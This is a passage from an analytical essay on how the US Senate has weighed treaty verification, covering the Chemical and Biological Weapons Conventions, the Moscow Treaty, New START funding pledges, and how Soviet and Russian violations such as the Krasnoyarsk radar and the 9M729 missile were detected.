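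Suppose, with invented numbers, that both countries spend a share of 0.25. A hawk with a *g* of 1.44 would most want his country to raise its share to 0.35. A dove with a *g* of 0.64 would most want to cut it to 0.15, even if the rival cut nothing. An ordinary senator therefore learns little from a dovish president's signature, because the president might sign even if he expected the other side to cheat.

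A hawkish senator who has studied the intelligence can supply the missing information. He would want much more in return for endorsing a dangerous treaty than a safe one, so if he settles for modest concessions, his colleagues can infer that the treaty is reasonably safe, even though they know the president bargained for the endorsement. Kreps and colleagues call these concessions a "ratification premium" and argue that dovish presidents have to offer a larger one than hawkish presidents.

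Their comparison of Nixon with Carter supports this, but Kyl fits the model badly. He was the Republicans' expert, and he refused even after obtaining a very large sum, which ought to have deterred the senators who relied on him from supporting the treaty. Perhaps he thought the treaty was too dangerous to support however much money he obtained, or perhaps he did not want to give Obama a victory. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot separate these motives, because strong partisanship and strong hawkishness produce the same behaviour.

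### Was the money delivered?

Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation warned a few months after the vote that the success of Obama's investment programme was "far from guaranteed" (Spring (2011), in *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*). His warning can be checked against the Congressional Research Service's frequently updated report, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The table combines that report's figures with those in the editions from 2011 to 2015.

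| Fiscal year | President's request | Congress provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $7.63 billion | $7.21 billion |
| 2013 | $7.58 billion | $6.97 billion |
| 2014 | $7.87 billion | $7.78 billion |
| 2015 | $8.31 billion | $8.01 billion |
| 2016 | $8.85 billion | $8.85 billion |

*Weapons Activities, not adjusted for inflation. Small changes in accounting affect comparisons between years.*

Congress provided most of the money late, and over the five years it gave about $1.4 billion, or 3.5 percent, less than Obama requested. The shortfall was largest in 2013, when automatic budget cuts took effect. The 2016 budget was still 39 percent larger than the 2010 budget. If the promised decade began in fiscal 2012, reaching $85 billion would have required about $9.2 billion a year over the remaining five years, close to the $9.24 billion Obama requested for 2017.

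In February 2012, a year after New START took effect, the Obama administration put off one of the two promised buildings, the plutonium building at Los Alamos, for at least five years. The Senate's condition had required Obama only to certify what he intended to do, so a senator who had voted for the treaty because of that building could do little except complain.

Earlier promises had also been hard to enforce, and Medalia blames their vague wording. Supporters of the test ban could cite new supercomputers and 13 annual assessments that the weapons were safe and reliable, while critics could quote Robert Gates, the defence secretary, on a "serious brain drain" among weapons designers. By 2009 manufacturers had stopped making one of the two main types of seismometer in a worldwide network that helps detect nuclear tests, and the other type's failure rate had tripled in ten years. The Senate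 had never made the 1999 safeguards binding, but a government that took Safeguard D seriously would have replaced those instruments sooner.

### Insurance or payment?

Defenders of these bargains describe them as insurance. Better sensors make cheating easier to catch, and working factories and spare warheads let the United States respond if it misses something. The New START resolution reflects this reasoning in its call for enough production capacity to hedge "against possible international developments or technical problems".

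The pledges can also be seen as giving senators things they wanted anyway. Kyl asked for modernization two years before there was a treaty to verify, and Nunn wanted a larger defence budget regardless of what happened to the listening posts. The old steam plant would have needed replacing even if Russia had never cheated.

Both readings can be true, since the same factory can serve both purposes. But if senators had mainly wanted insurance against undetected cheating, they would probably have asked for more satellites, sensors and analysts, as the Intelligence Committee did in 1988. Nunn and Kyl instead bargained mostly over weapons and the budgets to build them. Verification therefore probably mattered less to the senators whose votes these pledges won than their speeches suggested.

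## When has the Senate accepted a treaty it knew could not be well verified?

The Senate has approved at least two arms treaties that had no verification measures of their own, the Biological Weapons Convention in 1974 and the Moscow Treaty on strategic warheads in 2003. No senator voted against either. In 1997 it also approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose verification system the Congressional Research Service (2002) described as the most extensive and intrusive of any arms control treaty. American intelligence agencies had still warned that they could monitor the convention only poorly, and 26 senators voted no.

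### Biological weapons, 1974

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee noted in *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996) that the convention contains no verification provisions. The committee held its hearing on the convention on December 10, 1974 (*Prohibition of chemical and biological weapons*, 1974). By then the United States had renounced these weapons, destroyed its entire stockpile and converted its facilities to peaceful work.

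In his *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, Fred Iklé told senators that it would be difficult to verify compliance in closed societies, especially with the ban on development. But he considered the military value of biological weapons "dubious at best", because their effects were unpredictable and no military had experience with them. He reasoned that the treaty took no useful option away from the United States, and that "verifiability is therefore less important". He added that the weapons were morally repugnant, and that a widely accepted ban might prevent a secret military competition in biology.

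Harold Brown later promised that the United States would detect any cheating that mattered under SALT II, but Iklé made no such promise for this treaty. His argument also had a gap, since Soviet generals might want biological weapons even if American generals did not, and those weapons could kill Americans. Rejecting the treaty, however, would not have closed that gap, because the United States would still have had no biological weapons and no inspectors in the Soviet Union.

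Iklé asked senators not to treat the convention as a precedent for agreements that lacked these special conditions. Six days later they approved it 90 to 0, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 1117*.

The committee had argued much longer over the other treaty before it that day, the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The dispute was over whether the protocol covered tear gas and herbicides, which American forces might still want to use. To win consent, President Ford offered to renounce most first use of both in war, with exceptions such as rescuing downed pilots.

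### A ban on weapons that ordinary factories could make

The Chemical Weapons Convention required its members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them within ten years, along with the factories that made them. It also opened commercial chemical plants to international inspectors, because many of those plants could make weapons. In 1992 a team led by Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that converting a certain kind of pesticide plant to make weapons would cost a few thousand dollars for piping and seals, and several hundred thousand for specialized equipment. Data centres raise a similar problem, because the same machines can run permitted or forbidden work.

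The treaty's negotiators dealt with this by sorting chemicals into three lists, which the Arms Control Association's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* describes. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and ingredients with no significant commercial use. Schedule 2 chemicals have commercial uses in small quantities, and Schedule 3 chemicals in large ones. A plant that makes more than a set amount of a listed chemical must declare it and accept routine inspections to check the plant against its declaration.

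Because routine inspections were not designed to find secret work at undeclared sites, any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspect site, declared or not. The INF Treaty had not allowed such inspections. The host had to get inspectors to a declared site within 24 hours of their arrival in the country. The host could use "managed access" rules to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, but it had to make every reasonable effort to show that it was complying.

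The intelligence agencies assessed these rules in a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1993. Jon Kyl later put a declassified passage into the Congressional Record (1997). The agencies called their ability to monitor compliance "severely limited and likely to remain so for the rest of the decade". They wrote that challenge inspections at undeclared sites "can be thwarted by a nation determined to preserve a small, secret program". Such a nation could exploit the delays and the managed access rules. William Webster, the former director of central intelligence, had testified that Libya could remove all traces of weapons production from a plant in less than 24 hours, and by some accounts in eight and a half hours.

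The weakness of the treaty's verification was partly an American choice. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994), administration officials said the final rules for challenge inspections largely followed an American proposal. The United States wanted to inspect other countries' sites but also to protect its own military and commercial secrets.

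The committee largely shared the agencies' pessimism. It thought some countries would probably join the treaty and keep chemical weapons anyway, and that the easiest way to do this would be to leave part of an existing stockpile undeclared and store it in a small, ordinary building.

Experts disagreed about how much a country determined to cheat could hide from inspectors. Karen Jansen, an Army officer who had led a United Nations inspection team in Iraq, argued that trained inspectors could tell when something was wrong even without finding a weapon. In a sugar factory, her colleagues had found machinery for making chemical bomb casings. The intelligence agencies drew the opposite lesson from Iraq, because inspectors there had far broader rights than the new treaty would give them, and the agencies still did not expect a full account of Iraq's chemical weapons.

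Yet the agencies supported the treaty. Their chief arms control specialist told the committee that it would be "a net plus" in assessing chemical threats, because it would give them declarations and inspection results they could not otherwise get. John Kerry of Massachusetts, then a member of the committee, argued that this information mattered more than the agencies' low confidence. He said they had to look for foreign chemical weapons with or without a treaty, so senators should ask whether the treaty would make that job easier.

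This argument was stronger than it had been for SALT II, because the law already required the United States to destroy its chemical weapons, whether or not other countries gave up theirs. Kenneth Adelman, who had run the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under Reagan, could therefore write, "Granted, the treaty is virtually unverifiable," and endorse it in the same article.

### The case against the chemical treaty

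Kyl agreed that the American stockpile should go, but he complained that the treaty would bring new costs without disarming the countries that worried him. Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea had not signed it, and a member caught cheating faced no automatic punishment beyond possibly losing its privileges under the treaty. He also said the treaty did not ban phosgene or hydrogen cyanide, two poison gases of the First World War, because industry uses them. In fact, the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon covered any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon. Whether a tank of phosgene was legal therefore depended on what its owner planned to do with it, which is hard for an inspector to establish.

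Most of the burdens Kyl listed would fall on Americans. He put the direct cost to taxpayers at up to $200 million a year. The government expected the treaty to affect 3,000 to 8,000 companies, including makers of coffee, beer and paint. They would have to file reports, and some would have to admit foreign inspectors, who might learn trade secrets. Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming, one of the five senators who had voted against the INF Treaty, had complained in 1994 that the inspections were not good enough at "catching the bad guys" but still intruded on innocent businesses.

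As an alternative to the treaty, Kyl wanted to deter the use of chemical weapons by punishing it severely. But he recalled that after Iraq used them in the 1980s, governments could not even agree to name Iraq in a statement of condemnation. This supported his doubts about enforcing the treaty, but it gave equal reason to doubt that governments would carry out the punishment he proposed.

Supporters replied that the United States would lose no military capability by joining the treaty. Jeff Bingaman, a New Mexico Democrat, said in the Congressional Record for April 24, 1997, that this made it different from every other treaty he had considered as a senator. Most required the United States to give something up so that others would too, but Reagan had already decided to destroy the American chemical stockpile. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that month that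 American forces did "not need chemical weapons to provide an effective deterrent" (Congressional Record).

This did not satisfy everyone. The United States had at first wanted to keep 500 tons until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined, and President George H. W. Bush dropped that demand only in 1991. Wallop thought Bush was wrong and wanted the United States to keep a small stock for retaliation. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* made a similar argument. Congress could repeal the law that required destruction, but the treaty had no end date, so it did take something away from people who wanted the weapons back.

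### Thirty-three conditions

Supporters had put off a vote in September 1996 because they lacked 67 senators. By April 1997 the Clinton administration and Senate leaders had agreed on 28 conditions, but Republicans wanted five more. Four of those five would have kept the United States out of the treaty until the president made certifications that he could not make in time, if ever.

Condition 33, on verification, required the president to certify high confidence that American intelligence would detect the illegal production or storage of a single metric ton of chemical agent within a year. A supporter of the treaty told the Senate, in the Congressional Record (1997) for April 23, that no president could ever certify this. He accepted that a determined country could probably hide a small programme, but thought one ton was the wrong test. Iran and Iraq had used tens of tons a month against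 each other without changing the course of their war, and Defense Department studies found that seriously disrupting American supply lines would take several hundred to a thousand tons.

The Intelligence Committee had mentioned much smaller amounts. It thought a country planning to fight only its neighbours might need 100 tons or less, and that even one ton could matter politically or militarily in a terrorist attack. So a hidden stockpile too small to stop an American army could still devastate a neighbour. Supporters mostly measured the threat to American forces, which made the treaty look easier to verify.

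The Senate struck condition 33 and the others that would have blocked ratification. One of these would have made the United States wait for countries such as China, North Korea and Libya to join. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 46* shows that 71 senators voted to strike that condition and 29, all Republicans, voted to keep it. At least three of those 29 then voted for the treaty, since only 26 senators voted against it.

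The 28 agreed conditions acknowledged the monitoring problem without solving it. Condition 10, printed in the Congressional Record (1997), cited the agencies' "low level of confidence" and required briefings on compliance at least four times a year and an annual report on individual countries. Condition 13 required the president to seek a challenge inspection if he found persuasive evidence of a serious violation, and to ask the Senate for a resolution supporting continued membership if the violation continued for more than a year.

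Other conditions protected Americans from the inspectors. If an owner refused a challenge inspection, the government would need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51*. Inspectors could not send chemical samples from American sites to laboratories abroad. Congress later passed a law that let the president block a challenge inspection. These protections probably helped the treaty pass but also made it harder to verify, because other governments could demand similar exceptions.

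Chuck Hagel, a newly elected Nebraska Republican, said he would have voted against the original version. The conditions and a letter from Clinton to Trent Lott, the Republican leader, helped change his mind, and Lott also voted yes. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997) lists 29 Republicans and all 45 Democrats in favour.

### The Moscow Treaty, 2003

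George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the three-page Moscow Treaty in May 2002. Each country promised to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by December 31, 2012. The treaty had no timetable for reductions, no inspections and no requirement to destroy warheads removed from deployment.

Secretary of State Colin Powell told senators that the administration "did not seek any new verification measures", as Boese (2002) reported in *Senate Reviews U.S.-Russian Nuclear Reductions Treaty*. Bush had chosen the American force level independently of Russia's, and Powell suggested that the United States would make its cuts even if Russia made none: "What we are doing in this treaty, we were going to do anyway." If American cuts did not depend on Russian ones, the United States had much less need to check whether Russia had made them.

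Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, testified instead that the administration had repeatedly raised verification but had run out of time. Cortino (2025), in *Negotiating Stability*, drew on interviews with people connected to the negotiations and also reported that talks on verification had stalled. Powell may therefore have been presenting a failed negotiation as a deliberate choice, although his argument about the force level did not depend on why the talks had failed.

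Senators repeatedly asked about the Moscow Treaty's lack of verification measures. Powell answered that the inspections and data exchanges under START would supply enough information until it expired in December 2009. But the Moscow Treaty's limit applied only on the last day of 2012. Unless the two governments agreed on something new, American inspections would end three years before the limit applied.

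Democrats raised most of the objections this time. Kerry said there was "a certain fiction" in the reductions, because the Bush administration planned to keep up to 2,400 of the withdrawn warheads ready for redeployment. But even the critics saw the treaty as a step forward, and rejecting it would not have produced inspections.

The Senate approved the Moscow Treaty by 95 votes to 0. Republicans praised its simplicity. Kyl called it "a masterstroke" and welcomed its lack of monitoring provisions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Verification, GOP style* (2010). *Verification, GOP style* accused Republicans of a double standard over New START.

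### What the three treaties had in common

Three explanations fit at least some of these votes: the treaty required the United States to give up little, the United States had other ways to monitor compliance, and senators trusted the president who sponsored the treaty.

| | Biological weapons, 1974 | Chemical weapons, 1997 | Moscow Treaty, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the United States | Almost none; stockpile already destroyed | No stockpile it planned to keep, but new burdens on companies | Almost none; cuts already planned |
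| Monitoring besides ordinary intelligence | None | The treaty's own declarations and inspections | START inspections until 2009 |
| President seeking consent | Ford, a Republican | Clinton, a Democrat | George W. Bush, a Republican |
| Vote | 90–0 | 74–26 | 95–0 |

The Senate approved the Biological Weapons Convention unanimously without any other monitoring, so such monitoring cannot have been essential for approval. Of the three treaties, the one with the most verification also had the most votes against it.

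Treaties probably had an easier time in the Senate when senators trusted the president who backed them. Both unanimous votes came under Republican presidents, while all 26 votes against the chemical treaty came from Republicans under Clinton, a Democrat. Clinton's supporters could point out that Reagan had begun the negotiations and Bush had signed the treaty, which made it easier for Republicans like Lott to vote yes. But three cases are too few to separate the effect of the president's party from that of the treaty's burdens.

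All three cases fit the explanation that the Senate accepts a treaty it can't verify well when the United States would give up little it still wants. Having already stopped an activity is not enough. The United States had stopped nuclear testing well before the 1999 vote, yet many senators wanted to keep the option to test. Few people in 1974 wanted biological weapons back, and by 1997 the Joint Chiefs did not want chemical weapons back either, though Wallop and others had wanted to keep some.

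The chemical treaty was also harder to pass because Iklé's main argument did not apply to it. Armies had used chemical weapons in the First World War and again in the 1980s, so senators could not assume that a cheat would gain nothing from them. In April 1997 three former defence secretaries testified together against the treaty, which Jesse Helms believed had never happened before, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Unlike the other two treaties, it also let opponents object to inspections on behalf of companies in their states, such as paint makers, so even a senator who cared little about Libyan nerve gas could have a reason to vote no.

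## Did monitoring catch the violations that followed?

Opponents of these treaties usually warned that cheating would go undetected. Moscow did break several agreements, and American intelligence found most of the large violations now known, though sometimes years after they began. Nobody knows what share of all cheating it caught, because violations that are still secret can't be counted. The known cases do show how violations were discovered and what Washington gained by exposing them.

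| Case | How and when the United States found out | Formal public charge | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Satellite, July 1983 | January 1984 | Soviet admission in 1989 |
| SS-25 missile | Tracking of flight tests, 1983 | January 1984 | The Soviets deployed it |
| SS-23s in Eastern Europe | East German announcement, early 1990 | February 1991 | Their owners destroyed them, Bulgaria last, in 2002 |
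| 9M729 cruise missile | American intelligence, by about 2011 | July 2014 | Russia deployed it; the INF Treaty ended in 2019 |
| Refusal of New START inspections | Russian notice, August 2022 | January 2023 | Russia suspended the treaty |
| Alleged Chinese nuclear test of June 2020 | Not disclosed | February 2026 | China denies it |

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on each country's edge, facing outward, because a radar deep inside could help direct interceptors. In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was almost 3,000 miles from the north-eastern Soviet border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

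The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that builders had been at work for several years by then. Missing a ten-storey building for that long was embarrassing. But analysts did not expect it to operate until 1987, so the United States had about four years to respond before the radar could affect the military balance.

The discovery leaked almost at once. On August 5 the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) described the satellite photographs and called the Reagan administration "strangely silent". Reagan formally accused Moscow the following January, six months after the discovery.

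American analysts feared that the radar could be the "battle manager" of a nationwide missile defence. Soviet officials replied that it tracked objects in space, which at least one of them knew was untrue. In a note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward, across Soviet territory, and that its purpose was to cover missile attack from the north-east. This suggests that it was an early-warning radar built where the treaty prohibited one. Hafemeister judged that it had no military significance for shooting down American missiles.

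In July 1988 the Soviet Union offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. That commitment would have constrained Reagan's missile defence programme. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* prints the American instructions for that year's review of the treaty, which were to press for dismantlement but not to negotiate over it. Five years after the radar's discovery, the Pentagon was still leading a study of how to respond.

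Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze finally told his parliament in October 1989 that the radar was "an open violation", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported.

### Encrypted tests and a second new missile

The radar was one of seven Soviet violations that Reagan reported to Congress in January 1984. Two others concerned SALT II, which both governments had said they would observe although it never took effect. The treaty allowed each side one new type of ICBM, and the Soviets were already testing the SS-24 when they began testing the SS-25 in early 1983. They also encrypted more than 90 percent of the SS-25's test data, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* (1984).

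Moscow said the SS-25 was a permitted update of an older missile, the SS-13. American sensors had detected the new missile quickly, but the encrypted data would have helped show whether it differed from the SS-13 by more than the permitted 5 percent. An American official had warned of this problem in 1979.

Experts disagreed about how much such violations mattered. In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists said that all the charges, if true, would amount strategically to "not much." The United States had 5,000 warheads on submarines that the Soviets could not find, so only a new missile defence system might weaken its deterrent. The Heritage Foundation was more worried by the pattern of violations. It cited reports that the Soviets had also begun jamming American satellites during missile tests, which would have damaged the monitoring that every other limit depended on.

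Reagan cited Soviet violations in May 1986 when he announced that the United States would no longer observe SALT II's limits. By then the Soviets had begun to deploy the SS-25.

### The missiles that East Germany announced

American intelligence did worse with the SS-23, a short-range missile that the INF Treaty banned. The Soviet Union was to destroy all of its SS-23s by November 1, 1989, and it did destroy the 239 it had declared. But early in 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating SS-23s of its own. The United States learned only then that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had a total of 72. These missiles had escaped the treaty, and they made up nearly a quarter of the declared and undeclared SS-23s combined.

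Moscow said it had transferred the missiles before the treaty took effect, to countries that were not parties to it. American inspectors could visit declared Soviet bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, but they had no right to search those countries' own bases. Hafemeister explains that the negotiators left this gap partly because Washington had not asked about such transfers, to avoid discussing the Pershing I missiles that West Germany owned and controlled jointly with the United States.

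In September 1991 the American government concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith and had probably broken the treaty's rules on destroying re-entry vehicles, the part of a missile that carries the warhead. The 72 missiles mattered in 1988 because they could have reached NATO forces in a war. By the time Washington found out about them, the Soviet Union was losing control of the countries that held them.

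### The Senate asks for an accounting

In 1992 senators tried to get an overall judgment of Soviet compliance. Jesse Helms had long argued that the Soviets would cheat massively, and Foreign Relations Committee staff, including Hafemeister, wanted the executive branch to test that claim. Condition Seven of the resolution on START gave the president 180 days to compare the military significance of Soviet violations and Soviet compliance under five agreements: the SALT I limits on offensive weapons, the ABM Treaty, SALT II, INF and START. He also had to explain how each dispute over a violation had ended.

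The March 1993 answer had 11 pages on violations, 2.3 on compliance and 1.3 on the comparison. Its title no longer included the words "military significance." Its overall verdict on the INF Treaty, given in a single sentence, was that the treaty's achievements had on balance strengthened Western security.

Apart from the SS-23s, the report listed six INF violations. Inspectors found two SS-12 missiles at a base that should have been empty. Soviet crews moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times when they should have carried them separately, though they notified the Americans of those trips. For ten days in March 1990, the Soviets refused to let inspectors X-ray missiles leaving the Votkinsk plant. Hafemeister attributes most of these problems to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure, and thinks none was militarily significant.

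The report left out figures the committee had already published. The Soviets had destroyed 1,846 missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads, while the United States had removed 856 warheads. Hafemeister also wanted an estimate of what those warheads could have done to allied targets, since the committee had used a similar model of a nuclear exchange to examine START.

Counting pages is a crude test, because a violation takes longer to explain than a destroyed missile. Hafemeister also goes too far when he treats it as obvious that the Cold War could not have ended peacefully without the INF Treaty. But he is right that the report didn't make the comparison the Senate had asked for, so senators still had no official answer on whether the violations outweighed the reductions.

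### Russia's banned cruise missile

The most serious violation of the INF Treaty came after short-notice inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and the United States had to rely on its own intelligence. Russia began developing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, probably in the mid-2000s, and started flight tests late in that decade.

Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had disguised the tests. Russia first fired the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal by itself. To establish a violation, analysts had to show that both involved the same missile.

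The Senate knew nothing of this when it approved New START in December 2010. Christopher Bond's critique of that treaty had listed Russian violations of most major agreements, with the INF Treaty as the main exception. Smith, who had worked on the critique, believes New START would "surely" have failed if senators had known. That is plausible, since seven of the 13 Republicans who voted for the treaty could have defeated it by voting no.

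By about the end of 2011, American officials were seriously concerned about the 9M729 missile. They raised it with Moscow in May 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014, so senators without access to the intelligence waited more than two years. Russia denied the charge, saying the missile could not fly far enough to break the treaty, and made its own accusations about American missile defence launchers in Romania. Russia had begun deploying the missile by early 2017, and the United States withdrew from the treaty on August 2, 2019.

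In March 2017 General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress that the missile threatened most NATO facilities in Europe, but in July he told Congress that Russia gained no advantage in Europe from the missiles it had deployed, given their location. A government can therefore detect a clear violation and still be unsure how much it matters.

### New START without inspectors

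The United States did not need to investigate to discover Russia's breach of New START. Both countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia told the United States that it would not let inspectors return for the time being, blaming Western sanctions and travel restrictions. That November, Lewis and Stein (2022) asked in *New New START or New Finish?* how inspections could work at all during a conventional war.

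In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections and refusing to meet to discuss them. The department thought Russia was probably under the limit of 1,550 warheads at the end of 2022, but might have exceeded it slightly during parts of the year. Without inspections, the department could not certify compliance. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation on February 21, while promising to respect the limits. Washington then stopped sharing its own data.

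Bond warned in 2010 that Russia might obstruct inspections and leave the United States without a good way to check the warhead limit. This happened, though there is no public evidence that Russia used the opportunity to build a much larger force. Smith's explanation in 2020 for Russia's apparent compliance up to then was that Russia could legally prepare to add warheads quickly, so it had little need to cheat.

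New START expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without any caps for the first time in more than half a century (Associated Press, *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China*, 2026). Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, 2026). Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

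The United States and Russia reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed in *(Just Like) New START is Over* shortly after New START expired. The deal did not lead to a treaty. In July Russia's ambassador in Geneva complained that the United States was prepared to put stored warheads back on its missiles, the same kind of breakout that Bond had feared from Russia. At the end of September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

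President Trump wants a cap on American, Russian and Chinese warheads. China has more than 600 by Pentagon estimates, while the other two countries have over 5,000 each, so China has been unenthusiastic about the idea. Trump said he got "a very positive response" from Xi Jinping in May, but the Chinese foreign minister's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

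Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, and officials expected little from the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). The leaders promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. An analyst quoted in Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (2026) thought China had avoided committing to three-way negotiations. Nothing agreed so far replaces New START's limits or inspections.

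### Did exposure bring compliance?

Supporters of arms control can point out that the United States found the Krasnoyarsk radar before it was operating and identified the 9M729 before Russia deployed it. No one has ever found the hidden force of SS-20s that Helms feared. Critics can answer that the Soviets kept the SS-25, that the radar stood for six years before Moscow admitted the breach, and that Russia never gave up the 9M729.

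Both are right about those cases, but exposure worked better on smaller matters. When American officials complained about how the Soviets moved missiles under the INF Treaty, the Soviets changed their practice. They also let the X-rays at Votkinsk resume after the Americans adjusted their procedures. Moscow lost little by making these corrections, and it wanted the treaty to work. Mikhail Gorbachev also had a reason to give up the radar, which had become an obstacle to START. By the 2010s Russia apparently valued its new missile more than the INF Treaty, and better evidence would probably not have changed its mind.

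In 2019 the United States responded to Russia's violation by leaving the INF Treaty, whereas many critics of SALT had expected Washington to detect violations and do nothing. Withdrawal allowed the United States to build missiles similar to Russia's, but it also ended Russia's obligation to destroy its own.

Governments have also agreed to fewer inspections since the Cold War. Wan, Tefera and colleagues counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. They attribute the decline to lost trust between governments, though several of the 1990s treaties are still in force and so did not need replacing.

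### Accusations of secret nuclear tests

The newest charges concern the kind of small explosion that troubled senators in 1999. In 2019 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was "probably" conducting low-yield nuclear tests, but he published no data to support this. The State Department raised concerns about China the same year, without accusing it of a violation.

The State Department went much further on February 6, 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, its senior arms control official, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons (Liang, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, 2026). He said China had muffled its explosions by decoupling, setting them off in large underground cavities. Another official later put the magnitude of the 2020 event at about 2.75, from a signal recorded at a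 station in Kazakhstan (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

The test ban's monitoring organization did not confirm the charge. Its head, Robert Floyd, said the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were "far below that level", so the data alone could not establish their cause. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found some features consistent with an explosion. But it warned that an earthquake can look similar when the evidence comes mainly from one good station, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

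A rough calculation makes the claim hard to dismiss. By the formula for Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to an unmuffled explosion of about 5 tons. Liang cites a National Academies finding that a cavity in rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, which would put the real yield at roughly 100 to 200 tons. The largest reduction on record, in salt, was a factor of 70, which would put it at nearly 400 tons. But the signal also fits a small unmuffled blast or an earthquake.

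In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of one tunnel area at the Chinese test site, taken in March 2020 and three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. This is weak evidence either way, since the site is large and an underground test might leave nothing visible to a satellite. The American government may have better intelligence, but it has not published enough for outsiders to check the allegation.

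The timing also raised suspicion. The charge came more than five years after the event and just over three months after Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis". China called the charge a pretext. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest a more innocent reason for the delay, which is that American experiments with chemical explosives between 2021 and 2023 may have helped analysts reinterpret the old data. The United States carried out another such experiment on September 30, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026).

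If China did conduct the test, it could have learned something useful. The National Academies judged that explosions below 100 tons can help with safety and simple low-yield weapons, and that explosions between 100 and 1,000 tons can help improve weapon designs. That supports Jon Kyl's 1999 argument that small tests can matter, although one test of uncertain size would not change the balance between China and the United States.

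An on-site inspection might have settled the question, but no government can request one until the test ban takes effect, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of the United States and China. The test ban organization was rehearsing for such inspections in Namibia in November 2026, with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, according to Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026).

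The United States and China have discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, which China reportedly suggested first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). Rodgers and Bermudez had proposed visits to the test sites themselves, which would be more likely to show what happens in the tunnels at Lop Nur.

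## Were the verification objections sincere?

Nobody can observe a senator's motives, so a charge of bad faith has to rest on what the senator said and did. A senator who sincerely objects to a treaty's verification should apply the same standard whichever party holds the White House, be able to say how much verification would be enough, and vote for the treaty if someone fixes the defect. The objection should also grow stronger when monitoring gets worse and weaker when it improves. Failing one of these tests does not prove that the objection was a pretext, because treaties differ and circumstances change. Supporters should face the same tests, since they can play down gaps in monitoring.

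### The double-standard charge

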